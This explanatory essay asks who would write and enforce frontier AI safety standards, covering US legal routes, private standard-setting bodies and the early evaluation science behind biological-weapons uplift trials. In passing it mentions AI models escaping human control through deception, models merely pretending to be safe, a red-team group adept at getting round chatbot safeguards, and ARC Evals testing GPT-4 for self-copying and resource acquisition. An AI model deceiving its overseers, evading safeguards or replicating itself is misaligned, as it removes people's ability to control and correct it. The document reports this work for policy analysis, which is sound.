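# Who would write frontier AI safety standards under the 2023 regulatory proposals

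## What did the 2023 proposals want from safety standards?

Frontier AI safety standards are written, repeatable requirements for how companies develop, test and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2023 researchers and company executives proposed several plans to regulate those models, and the plans relied on such standards. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee on 16 May that a new agency should license the most powerful systems and "ensure compliance with safety standards", as quoted in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. Hardly any such standards existed, and it was unclear who would write them.

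Frontier AI still has no equivalent of ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can document the case that a model is safe, draws this contrast and leaves the gap to future research. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three frontier AI bills under consideration in Washington in December 2026. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would hold models to standards that the government sets, while the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

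### Models, tests and standards

The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) described in some detail where the standards were supposed to come from, and it gave the debate much of its vocabulary. It defines a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such capabilities include letting a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, causing catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception.

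The "could" is deliberate, since in July 2023 the authors did not think any deployed model had reached this level. They wanted rules in place for the next generation because nobody could reliably predict which model would reach that level first. They suggested training computation as a rough marker, with a possible threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations, perhaps more than any model had used at the time. They conceded that their definition was too loose for a statute, and some of them preferred a different one.

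Anderljung and colleagues want requirements that apply during development, at release and afterwards, because a single check at release would miss much of the danger. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, even after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to other software. Developers also have no dependable way to stop people from misusing a released model. Finally, models can spread beyond the people who were given access. Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA in February 2023, and within a week people had posted its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on several websites.

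Much of the scheme depends on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. In 2023, evaluators typically defined a behaviour the model should not show and then tried to elicit it, largely by red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the model. The result means little without a baseline. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, the evaluator has to ask how much easier the model makes the job. OpenAI took this approach when it assessed GPT-4.

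The official US definition of "standard", from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2016), is broad. It includes rules, test methods, procedures and management practices meant for "common and repeated use", but excludes institutional codes of ethics. It therefore covers a test protocol that any developer can repeat, but not a company's promise to act responsibly.

The content of a standard matters as much as who writes it. A process standard specifies a step the developer must take but not what the step has to find. For example, it might require a developer to repeat a short risk assessment on each released model every three months, one of the practices Anderljung and colleagues suggest. A performance standard specifies a measurable result and leaves the method to the developer. A hypothetical one might require a model's safeguards to block at least 99 of every 100 requests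 for help with a biological weapon in a set test.

OMB tells federal agencies to prefer performance standards where these are feasible and appropriate, which they may not be for general-purpose models. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare such a model to a Swiss army knife. A regulator can define good performance for a tumour classifier because it does one job, but nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with a foundation model. They expect performance standards to fail because of problems with monitoring and enforcement, and recommend rules that make developers actively manage their own risks, which in practice means process standards. Regulators could in principle tell firms exactly how to design and train their models, but The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* argues that they will almost surely never have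 the capacity to do so.

Complying with a process standard doesn't show that a model is safe, because a developer can carry out every step and still release a dangerous one. A dangerous model would fail a performance standard, but only if someone knows what to measure.

### From pilot practice to law

Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks for regulation: a process for creating and updating safety standards; ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, such as registration, mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection; and a way to get developers to comply with the standards. This could be voluntary certification, a supervisory authority with the power to fine, or a licence requirement for releasing and perhaps even developing a frontier model.

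The rest of the proposed regime largely depends on safety standards. Auditors need something to audit against, and under the licensing option a developer would earn its licence by showing compliance with "a specified set of safety standards". "Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges that even with all the building blocks in place, the main substance of the regime (what developers would actually have to do) would still be undefined.

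The proposals would start with AI developers, in partnership with civil society and academia, piloting practices that make development and release safer. These practices could evolve into best practices and standards, and in time be incorporated into national and international standards. Those standards could eventually become the basis for legal requirements.

For example, a company might test whether its new model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and other companies might copy the test. A national agency would then write it up as a common protocol, an international body would adopt the protocol, and a legislature or regulator would forbid the release of any model that has not gone through it. This way of making rules has a precedent in EU product-safety law, which has relied on outside standards for its technical detail since the 1980s.

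Still, the account lacks detail on the most important points. It qualifies every step with "could" or "eventually", gives no dates, and makes nobody responsible for deciding when a pilot is good enough to become a standard. The companies would also write the first draft, and much of a first draft tends to remain in the final version.

"Frontier AI Regulation" calls for sustained "multi-stakeholder" processes, which governments might coordinate, that include at least AI ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives. This minimum list omits specialists in biological weapons and cybersecurity, which is odd given the dangers the paper opens with, though it would involve experts from government agencies in testing models. Governments would also direct money and talent towards standards, help develop a profession of independent testers and auditors, and collect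 public comments.

In July 2023, standards writers had little to build on. "Frontier AI Regulation" cites a general risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, a standards hub in Britain, and the European Commission's request that the European standards bodies write standards for the coming AI Act. It describes standards specific to the most advanced models as nascent. More seriously, it admits that "we currently lack a robust, comprehensive suite of evaluation methods" that could put such standards into practice and capture the dangerous capabilities at issue. If that was right, choosing an author would not have been enough, because even a willing and competent one would have had trouble saying which test a model must pass.

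The paper names no organisation to write the standards. In a footnote on enforcement, the authors also decline to say which new or existing agency should supervise developers, though they call this "a very important question" and list it at the end of the paper among the practical details that still need work. In a short summary under the same main title, three of them (Anderljung, Schuett and Trager) ask whether the United States needs a new regulatory body and, if not, which department would be the natural choice.

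*From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 follow-up by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, contrasts a broad principle, that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, with a specific rule, that developers must evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities "following the protocol set forth in...". The sample rule breaks off where the protocol's name would go, which shows how specific the missing text would have to be. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and becoming more specific over time. That makes the lack of standards less of a problem at first, but someone still has to judge whether a developer has met the principle, and on what basis.

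### The first list

Anderljung and colleagues did offer a starting set of standards, meant as a minimum:

- Developers should carry out thorough risk assessments, drawing on evaluations of dangerous capabilities and of controllability, meaning how reliably a model does what its user or developer intends.
- They should bring in outside experts to examine the model independently, with enough access, time and money to do it properly.
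- They should follow a standard protocol that ties the conditions of release to the assessed risk.
- After release they should watch for new information about what the model can do, repeat the assessment when something significant turns up, and change the safeguards to match.

Some further practices would apply to frontier models in particular. Developers should avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next, predict a model's capabilities before training it, use the best available alignment techniques (methods for getting a model to act as its developers intend), set up internal audit, and protect the model from theft.

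Nearly all of these requirements concern process. The release protocol comes closest to a rule about results. A model assessed as having no severe risk would need no extra restrictions. Where the assessment left real uncertainty, the developer would monitor the model closely for a period, perhaps 12 months. A model with some severe risks and some safe uses could be released with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. If the developer could not reduce a severe risk "with sufficiently high confidence", it should not release the model. The proposal leaves both the required level of confidence and the test for it to be decided later. The limit on capability jumps is closer to a numerical rule. A standard could express it as a multiple of the computing power used to train the largest model "known to be safe", but the proposal does not give the multiple, and computing power is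 a training input that tracks danger only loosely.

The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98 percent agreed at least somewhat that the leading laboratories should assess risks and test for dangerous capabilities before release. Although the sample is small, the result supports including these topics in safety standards, but it doesn't show what a protocol should contain.

The paper behind this list had 24 authors. Seven of them, including three of the first six, gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation, and an eighth worked at Cohere For AI, the research arm of another model developer. OpenAI posted the paper on its own site on 6 July 2023, with a note from Anderljung and colleagues that authorship did not mean the individuals or their employers endorsed every claim. In their summary, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager call suspicion of industry bias "healthy". The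 paper concludes that self-regulation will probably not be enough and takes licensing seriously, so it does not read like a plea against regulation. But licensing can favour companies large enough to afford the licence, and the paper also warns that regulation can strengthen incumbents.

### Four possible writers, three tests

Four kinds of organisation could plausibly have written the standards:

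- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is an agency of the US Commerce Department that publishes technical guidance and has no power to regulate AI companies.
- The formal standards bodies adopt documents by consensus and vote, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) ranks two of them, ISO and IEC, which share a committee on AI, as the largest and best established in the field.
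- The AI companies could write rules for themselves, singly or through the Frontier Model Forum, the association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023.
- A regulator or a legislature could put the requirements straight into law.

More than one organization may contribute to the same standard. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a brief on the government bodies that several countries set up to test AI, distinguishes developing a standard, which involves identifying good practice and drafting guidelines, from setting it. A company could draft a standard that a formal body then adopts.

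Three tests help to tell the candidates apart: speed, expertise and force.

Whoever writes a standard must be fast enough to finish it, and then revise it, before the models have moved on. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and Anderljung and colleagues estimate that by December of that year DeepMind had developed a model that beat it on a wide range of benchmarks. They want standards that have broad agreement and also go through "rapid iteration", but seeking broad agreement makes rapid iteration harder. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* attributes the slowness of standards organisations to their duty to be inclusive and transparent. OMB's conditions for a consensus body also slow the work, because the body must be open to all interested parties, keep any single interest from dominating, allow time for objections and hear appeals. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), on the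 release of models whose weights anyone can download, treats ISO-style certification as the ideal but proposes interim measures because the process is too "sluggish".

Expertise includes both knowledge of the models and access to them. Anderljung and colleagues describe drawing out a model's hidden capabilities as something of an "art", and outside testers need both experience and a model to practise on, which favours the companies. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They do not claim to have proved these premises, and they accept that a reader who rejects them might want more rules sooner.

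A standard's force depends on both its legal effect and its strictness. Developers are free to ignore a strict standard that no law refers to, and a legal duty to follow a weak one changes little. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager look to government for legal effect, perhaps through an authority with the power to "translate standards into legally binding rules". Strictness is harder to secure, because it depends on what the drafters want. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest, yet they consider those developers best placed to work out what the safeguards should be.

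## How does a standard written outside government become binding?

A standard written outside government has no legal force until someone with authority attaches a consequence to ignoring it. In the United States, a regulator can do this by naming the standard in a regulation or making it a condition of a licence. A government buyer can write it into a contract, and a court can treat it as evidence of reasonable care. Congress can also let a private body write rules that take effect once an agency approves them. To compare these routes, suppose a private body has published a protocol for one required pre-release test, which checks whether a model can help with biological weapons.

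### Naming the standard in a regulation

Incorporation by reference makes an outside document legally binding by naming it in a law or regulation, without reprinting it. Congress can do this in a statute, but agencies do it more often, using powers Congress has already given them. An agency publishes a proposed rule that names the document and explains its purpose, takes public comments, and then issues the final rule. The Office of the Federal Register, which publishes federal regulations, must approve the incorporation, and the people affected must be able to obtain the text. After that, violating the standard carries the same penalties as any other violation of the regulation.

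For the biological weapons test, the regulation might need only one sentence requiring developers to complete a named edition of the protocol before releasing a covered model. A developer that skipped the test could face a fine even if its model turned out to be harmless. Because this would be only a process standard, the agency would also have to set a limit on acceptable results to keep a dangerous model off the market.

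An agency can incorporate only a specific edition of a document, so a later revision isn't binding until the agency amends its rule. This is a serious drawback in a field where tests quickly become outdated. In workplace safety, the delay has lasted half a century. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave the new federal safety agency two years to adopt existing consensus and federal standards without the usual rulemaking. The agency adopted them in bulk, and most of its chemical exposure limits still date from that period. OMB now requires agencies to periodically review their regulations to keep the incorporated standards current, but each update still requires a new rule.

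Access to the text can also be a problem, since many standards organisations sell their documents. OMB asks agencies to consider what a copy costs and whether the publisher will let people read it free online during the comment period. Publishing the questions in a biological weapons test, however, could spread dangerous knowledge and let developers train their models to pass. An agency would probably have to incorporate the test procedure but keep the questions confidential.

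The EU's nearest equivalent is the presumption of conformity. The standard remains voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the law.

### Why US agencies look outside first

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs US agencies to use voluntary consensus standards, which are developed through an open and balanced process, instead of standards the government writes for itself. OMB's Circular A-119 explains how to apply the Act in regulation and purchasing. An agency may depart from this preference where a consensus standard would be inconsistent with law or impractical, but it must send OMB a report giving its reasons. The Commerce Department has summarised these reports every year since 1997, and NIST's *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025) covers the 2024 fiscal year.

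The preference is weaker than it sounds, because OMB lets the agency judge whether a standard is "impractical". Under the circular, a standard is impractical if it would fail to serve the agency's regulatory needs, or would be inadequate, ineffectual or inefficient. The agency should also consider how well the standard protects public health and safety. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, as with frontier AI in 2023, an agency can use a private standard from outside the consensus system, invite a standards organisation to write one, or write its own. The 1995 Act would therefore not have stopped a regulator from drafting its own biological weapons test. It would mainly have required the regulator to explain its choice if a suitable consensus test already existed.

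A protocol written by a single AI company, or by a closed group of them, would not qualify as a voluntary consensus standard. An agency could still adopt it, but the Act's preference for consensus standards would not apply.

OMB also expects that mainly empirical methods of measurement or testing will ordinarily need less scrutiny from agencies than standards that rest on less objective factors. Testers can try to measure how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but deciding how much help is too much requires a judgment about acceptable risk, which measurement alone cannot settle. An agency could reasonably adopt a test written by outsiders and set the limit itself.

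### Licences, contracts and lawsuits

Licensing would let the government act before a developer breaches a standard, rather than fining it afterwards. Congress would have to forbid the release of certain models without a licence and choose an agency to issue licences. The agency could then make completing the protocol a condition of the licence. It would refuse a licence to a developer that skipped the biological weapons test, and could revoke the licence of one that faked the results. Financial supervisors already have this power over banks, as Anderljung and colleagues point out. They reserve licensing for the highest-risk AI activities, where there is evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate.

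Nuclear regulation combines licensing with incorporation by reference. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes a code for boilers and pressure vessels, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission names particular editions of it in its regulations and makes compliance a condition of reactor licences. The commission also adds its own conditions where it thinks the code falls short.

Purchasing terms are much simpler, because a government department can write the protocol into its contracts, often without any new law. The US Defense Department already requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow NIST computer security guidance that is otherwise voluntary for private companies. If an AI developer promised to run the biological weapons test and did not, the department could withhold payment or end the contract. If the developer falsely certified that it had run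 the test, it could also owe up to three times the government's losses, plus penalties, under the False Claims Act.

Government purchasing requirements have limited reach because a developer that does not want the contract can release an untested model to everyone else. Their effect on the leading companies depends on how much those companies want government business. Anderljung and colleagues see government purchasing mainly as a way to create demand for testing and auditing, which seems about right.

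Courts can give a standard some force even if no official has adopted it. Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A published standard is evidence of what a careful developer would have done, but the judge or jury can decide that reasonable care required more, or less. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court did not accept that as an excuse. An AI company could likewise lose a case despite following a standard that its whole industry had set too low.

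Suppose an attacker used an untested model to help make a pathogen. The victims' lawyers would produce the protocol and show that competing developers had followed it. The developer would argue that the attacker caused the deaths, or that the test would have found nothing, and either argument might succeed. Even if the victims won, the judgment would come after the attack, and the damages could exceed everything the company owned. A regulation already requiring the test would strengthen their case, since in many states breaking a safety rule can itself establish a lack of reasonable care, but they would still have to prove causation.

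### Private rules with an agency's approval

Congress has sometimes gone further and set up a permanent arrangement in which a private body drafts an industry's rules and a federal agency approves them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for example, drafts rules for firms that trade securities for customers. It is a private non-profit funded by its members, and nearly every firm that does this business with the public must join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

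FINRA's staff and committees draft a rule, and its board approves it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) notes that public members must outnumber industry members on that board. FINRA then files the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC must approve the rule if it is consistent with the securities laws and reject it otherwise. The initial deadline is 45 days from publication, which the SEC can extend to 90, and a contested proposal can take up to 240. If the SEC misses its deadline, the law treats the proposal as approved. Certain minor rules take effect on filing, though the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also add to, delete or change FINRA's rules through its own rulemaking.

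FINRA also enforces the rules. It investigates members, brings charges before its own hearing panels, and can fine, suspend or expel them. A member that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. The SEC can cancel or reduce a penalty on appeal but cannot increase it. An appeal to the SEC puts most penalties on hold but not an expulsion, an exception that later caused FINRA trouble in court.

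The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an electricity industry body, began with voluntary standards. Utilities founded it in 1968, after a large blackout in the north-eastern United States. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated NERC's standards. Congress responded in 2005 by making reliability standards mandatory. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC to write them, and the first binding ones took effect in 2007.

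A NERC drafting team, largely from the industry, writes a standard, and voters from different parts of the industry and its customers ballot on it. If it passes and NERC's board adopts it, NERC files it with FERC. FERC can approve the standard or send it back, but it cannot rewrite the text, and it must by law give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject. It did so after gunmen attacked a California substation in 2013. In March 2014 it gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard, and it approved the result that November. That is quick for a consensus process, though NERC already had staff, voting rules and decades of experience.

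NERC and its regional partners can fine a company for breaking a standard, and the maximum fine is more than $1 million per violation per day. They must first give the company notice and a chance to be heard, then report the penalty to FERC. The penalty cannot take effect until the 31st day after that report, which gives FERC time to review it.

An AI body on FINRA's model would draft the biological weapons protocol, file it with an agency and, once the agency approved it, fine or suspend developers that skipped the test. The agency could strengthen a weak protocol itself. On NERC's model, the agency could order the body to produce a protocol by a set date, but it would have to send back a weak draft and wait for a better one. NERC's model would suit an agency with few AI specialists if Schuett and colleagues are right that regulators are better at judging safeguards than at designing them.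 But a reluctant industry could drag out the redrafting for months.

### The constitutional limit

The US Constitution limits how much Congress can delegate the writing of standards to private bodies. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the government may use private bodies to help it regulate but may not give them governmental power without supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two Supreme Court cases about coal.

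In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that set wages and hours for coal miners according to agreements between the largest producers and the mine workers. Smaller producers had to comply with terms that their competitors had negotiated, which the Court called "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form." Congress amended the law, and the Court upheld the new arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). Boards of producers still proposed minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

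The Court considered the subject again in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires telephone companies to pay into a fund that makes service affordable, and a private non-profit company prepares the projections used to set the payments. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's work. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), it found that the FCC had kept all decision-making authority and relied on the company only for non-binding advice. The rubber-stamping argument failed because the company's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given", in the words that the Congressional Research Service quotes.

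Under the Court's test, it is fairly safe legally for a private AI body to draft standards, provided that an agency has to approve them. The test does nothing to make the standards good. An agency could satisfy it by approving every draft unread, and the biological weapons protocol would then be as strict as its drafters wanted.

The ruling also suggests that a new AI law would be safer without a provision like the one that treats the SEC's silence as approval, which fits awkwardly with a test that depends on the agency's consent. A regulation that required developers to follow whatever edition of a private protocol was current would be riskier still, because the private body could then change the law by revising its own document. Naming a fixed edition avoids this problem but makes updates slower.

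Private enforcement is more vulnerable to legal challenge than private drafting. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA was trying to expel through an expedited procedure. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025) describes the ruling as the first successful challenge to FINRA's enforcement power. The judges held, two to one, that expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision probably violates the private nondelegation doctrine. They left FINRA's broader structure alone. When Alpine asked the Supreme Court to consider that structure, FINRA (2025) objected that the appeals court had either not reached several of the firm's arguments or found them forfeited.

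Horse racing has produced a sharper disagreement. In 2020 Congress authorised a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to propose and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, objected in 2022 that the FTC could only check the proposals for consistency with the law, and Congress quickly gave the FTC power to change the rules. That settled the court's objection to the rule-writing but not to the enforcement, because the Authority can investigate, impose fines and sue without first asking the FTC. In June 2026, after reconsidering the case in light of *Consumers' Research*, the Fifth Circuit held that a right to FTC review at the end of the process does not make up for this lack of earlier control. Penalties take effect at once unless suspended, and a company under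 investigation may settle rather than wait for review.

The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. It reasoned that the government can review the Authority's penalties, and that the FTC could use its rulemaking power to require the Authority to ask permission before acting. The rulings differ partly because of the type of challenge, since the Sixth Circuit asked whether the law was invalid in every possible application. The US government has asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision, and the Congressional Research Service listed petitions from both cases as pending in September 2026.

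A private AI body that only published tests and certified companies that volunteered would probably raise none of these problems, because it would exercise no governmental power. The problems would arise if the law later made its approval compulsory. Nguyen and colleagues describe such a plan for a FINRA-like body, whose review before release would start as voluntary and then become a condition of deployment in the United States. If the largest AI companies controlled that body, a smaller competitor could compare itself to the coal producers of 1936. The body's strongest answer would be that an agency had approved the protocol and could have rejected it.

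Letting the private body block a release would be harder to defend. If it could keep a model off the market because of the model's results on a biological weapons test, and the agency could review that decision only afterwards, the developer could cite the Alpine ruling to challenge it. Under the cautious design, the private body would run the test and recommend a decision, and the agency would issue any order. The agency would then need enough expertise to act on the results, and would need to do so before the planned release.

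Congress could avoid the private nondelegation question by making the body part of the government. Courts have treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as governmental despite its corporate form, because the government created it, controls its board and sets its goals. Congress would then have to give the AI body a guiding principle for its rules, a requirement that courts have so far readily found to be met. Those who exercised significant authority in the body would have to be properly appointed as federal officers.

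## Was evaluation science ready to be written into standards?

Any of these legal routes could have imposed a binding test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, but in 2023 and early 2024 nobody had a test that could support a pass mark. Researchers and developers did know enough to write a process standard, under which a company would run certain tests, give outsiders access to the model and report the results.

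A test needs four properties before a regulator can reasonably make a release depend on it:

- A higher score has to mean a greater risk of real harm. A model that does well on virology exam questions may be little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.
- Different laboratories that test the same model should get about the same result.
- The testers have to make a serious effort to draw out what the model can do, since a half-hearted test makes any model look safe.
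- The people who rely on the test have to agree in advance which result is too dangerous, and what the developer must then do.

Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) asked for much the same. Apollo, which tests models for deception, compared the field with aviation. Pioneers in the early 1900s were mostly trying to get planes to fly, informal norms developed between about 1920 and 1950, and statistical analysis began to back the safety standards only after about 1960. Apollo would call a field "ready for law" once people widely agree on its techniques and know what follows from any given result. It thought tests of dangerous capabilities were far from that point. Evaluation researchers replied in the *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), supporting the overall message but objecting that Apollo was partly repeating existing work. The objection had some merit, since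 people had tested AI systems for decades, though not for help with weapons.

### What the early tests measured

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out the new field's plan. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, such as offensive hacking and weapons acquisition. As a rule of thumb, they proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims of its own. Extreme harm meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths.

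Most of the paper describes tests that researchers still had to build. A good set would cover many ways disaster could happen, bring out hidden capabilities and catch a model that was only pretending to be safe. The existing tests were few and rather modest. Google DeepMind was working on a game in which the model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Skill at this game is presumably related to skill at manipulation, but it is hard to say how many wins should worry a regulator.

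Two studies published in January 2024 came closer to measuring harm by testing whether a chatbot helps people plan a biological attack more than the internet already does.

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study at the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three people play attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write a plan. Four biology specialists and four security specialists then rated the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale. Plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). The specialists found no plan good enough to carry out.

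OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested individuals in a much shorter exercise. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. In a supervised session of up to five hours, each participant answered five questions covering the stages of an attack, and specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons.

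Both studies had a sensible baseline, but they measured only what people could write down, not whether they could grow or release anything. OpenAI acknowledged that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. One of RAND's chatbots refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web, so RAND's result partly reflects the chatbot's safeguards. OpenAI instead gave its experts a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. A standard would have to specify which version to test, because a model that looks harmless with its safeguards on can still help an attacker who gets round them.

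RAND's results also depended heavily on who was on each team. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with unusual backgrounds. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and they came last and third from last among the 15 teams. The other team, whose members were skilled at getting round chatbot safeguards, came first with a score of 5.24. However, its biology score came mainly from careful reading of published research, and fewer judges scored it, using an easier procedure. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than access to a chatbot. A second laboratory could therefore follow the same protocol with different recruits and get a different result.

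RAND's study is decent evidence that the chatbots of summer 2023 had no large effect on plans for a biological attack, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Its figures imply a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect, from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 0.8, and even a rise of 0.8 would have left the average plan well short of workable. Walsh (2024), discussing the limits of such studies in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND's conclusion that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. That conclusion is too firm for the data.

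### How many people a trial needs

OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. This limit is a problem for anyone writing a standard.

Suppose that 10% of people can complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, and 20% can do it with the help of a new model. The model has doubled the success rate, which any regulator would want to know. A trial puts 50 people in each arm, so on average 5 succeed in one arm and 10 in the other. Chance makes the observed gap vary from trial to trial, with a standard error of

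√(0.1 × 0.9/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 0.071,

or about 7 percentage points. Under the usual two-sided 5% test, researchers call a gap real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 14 points. The true gap is 10 points. The trial will therefore detect it only about 29% of the time, and in the other 71% of cases the developer can truthfully report that it found no significant difference.

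Statisticians usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect that matters. The number of people needed in each arm is then

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 196,

so the trial needs about 200 people in each arm, or 400 in all. With 25 in each arm, the size OpenAI used for each of its two groups, the chance of detection is about 17%. These figures don't describe OpenAI's own study, which mainly compared average scores and used one-sided tests. A one-sided test would raise the 29% to about 41%, which is still worse than a coin toss.

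Recruiting 400 people for every important release would be expensive. It would also give each new group practice in finding dangerous information, which is partly why OpenAI kept its study small. OpenAI vetted its participants, made them sign confidentiality agreements and spread the questions across different pathogens so that nobody learned a complete recipe. If several developers ran 400-person trials a few times a year, thousands of people would soon have had this training.

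A standard could avoid rewarding small trials by reversing the burden of proof. The developer would have to show that the whole confidence interval for the model's help was below some limit, and a small trial would usually fail this test. OpenAI made the related point that ordinary statistics guard against false alarms, while a missed danger may do far more harm here. But someone would have to set the limit before a developer could meet it.

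### Where to draw the line

OpenAI had no agreed limit to use, so it chose to treat a score of 8 out of 10 as worrying and counted how many people reached it. On almost every question, more people did so with GPT-4 than without, but again the differences were not significant. OpenAI said it did not know what size of increase would be dangerous, and that the answer would probably change as laboratory technology became easier to get.

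According to a footnote in the same study, the gain would have counted as statistically significant if OpenAI had looked only at total accuracy and had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The same data could therefore have supported either conclusion, depending on the analysis. A standard would need to fix the method of analysis before anyone saw the data, as medical regulators commonly expect of drug trials.

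Anderljung and colleagues wrote in July 2023 that it was not clear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". More research would help, but even if it showed that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, someone would still have to decide whether society should accept that increase. An authority can simply pick a number, as China did in early 2024 for chatbot output. Such a number is enforceable, but meeting it does not establish that a model is safe.

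### Same model, different scores

Even simple tests gave unstable results. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes the company's difficulties in using other people's tests on its own models. One was MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Changing the answer labels from (A) to (1), or adding a space before an answer, could change accuracy by about 5%. Some developers also used prompting methods known to raise the score, so comparisons between companies could be misleading.

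Apollo Research cites a worse case, in which small changes in prompt format moved the scores of some open models by as much as 76 percentage points. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) attributes part of the problem to scoring methods. A tester can ask the model for the letter of the right answer, or compare the probabilities it assigns to each full answer. Published papers have used both methods on the same benchmark, so readers cannot reliably compare the scores without knowing the exact settings.

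A standard can fix that problem fairly easily by requiring everyone to use the same settings, but the same settings may not suit every model. Anthropic trained Claude to expect conversations in a particular format. Stanford's HELM project, which ran a common set of tests on many companies' models, did not use that format, and Anthropic thought the results gave a misleading picture of Claude. This is serious for a test of dangerous capabilities, because the model that fits the common format worst would look the safest.

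How much effort testers make can even change which model scores highest. In late 2023 Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had beaten GPT-4 on MMLU, using a new way of combining many attempts at each question. GPT-4 scored higher when both models used a simpler method, the majority answer from 32 attempts. Days later Microsoft found a better way of prompting GPT-4 and narrowly took the record back. Apollo concludes that a negative result may last only until someone finds a better prompt.

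The early tests of GPT-4's autonomy had this weakness. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals (now METR), then a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could acquire resources, copy itself to other computers and adapt to obstacles. It found the model ineffective at these tasks. But the team had tested early versions without training them further for the tasks, and OpenAI released a more capable version that the team had not tested.

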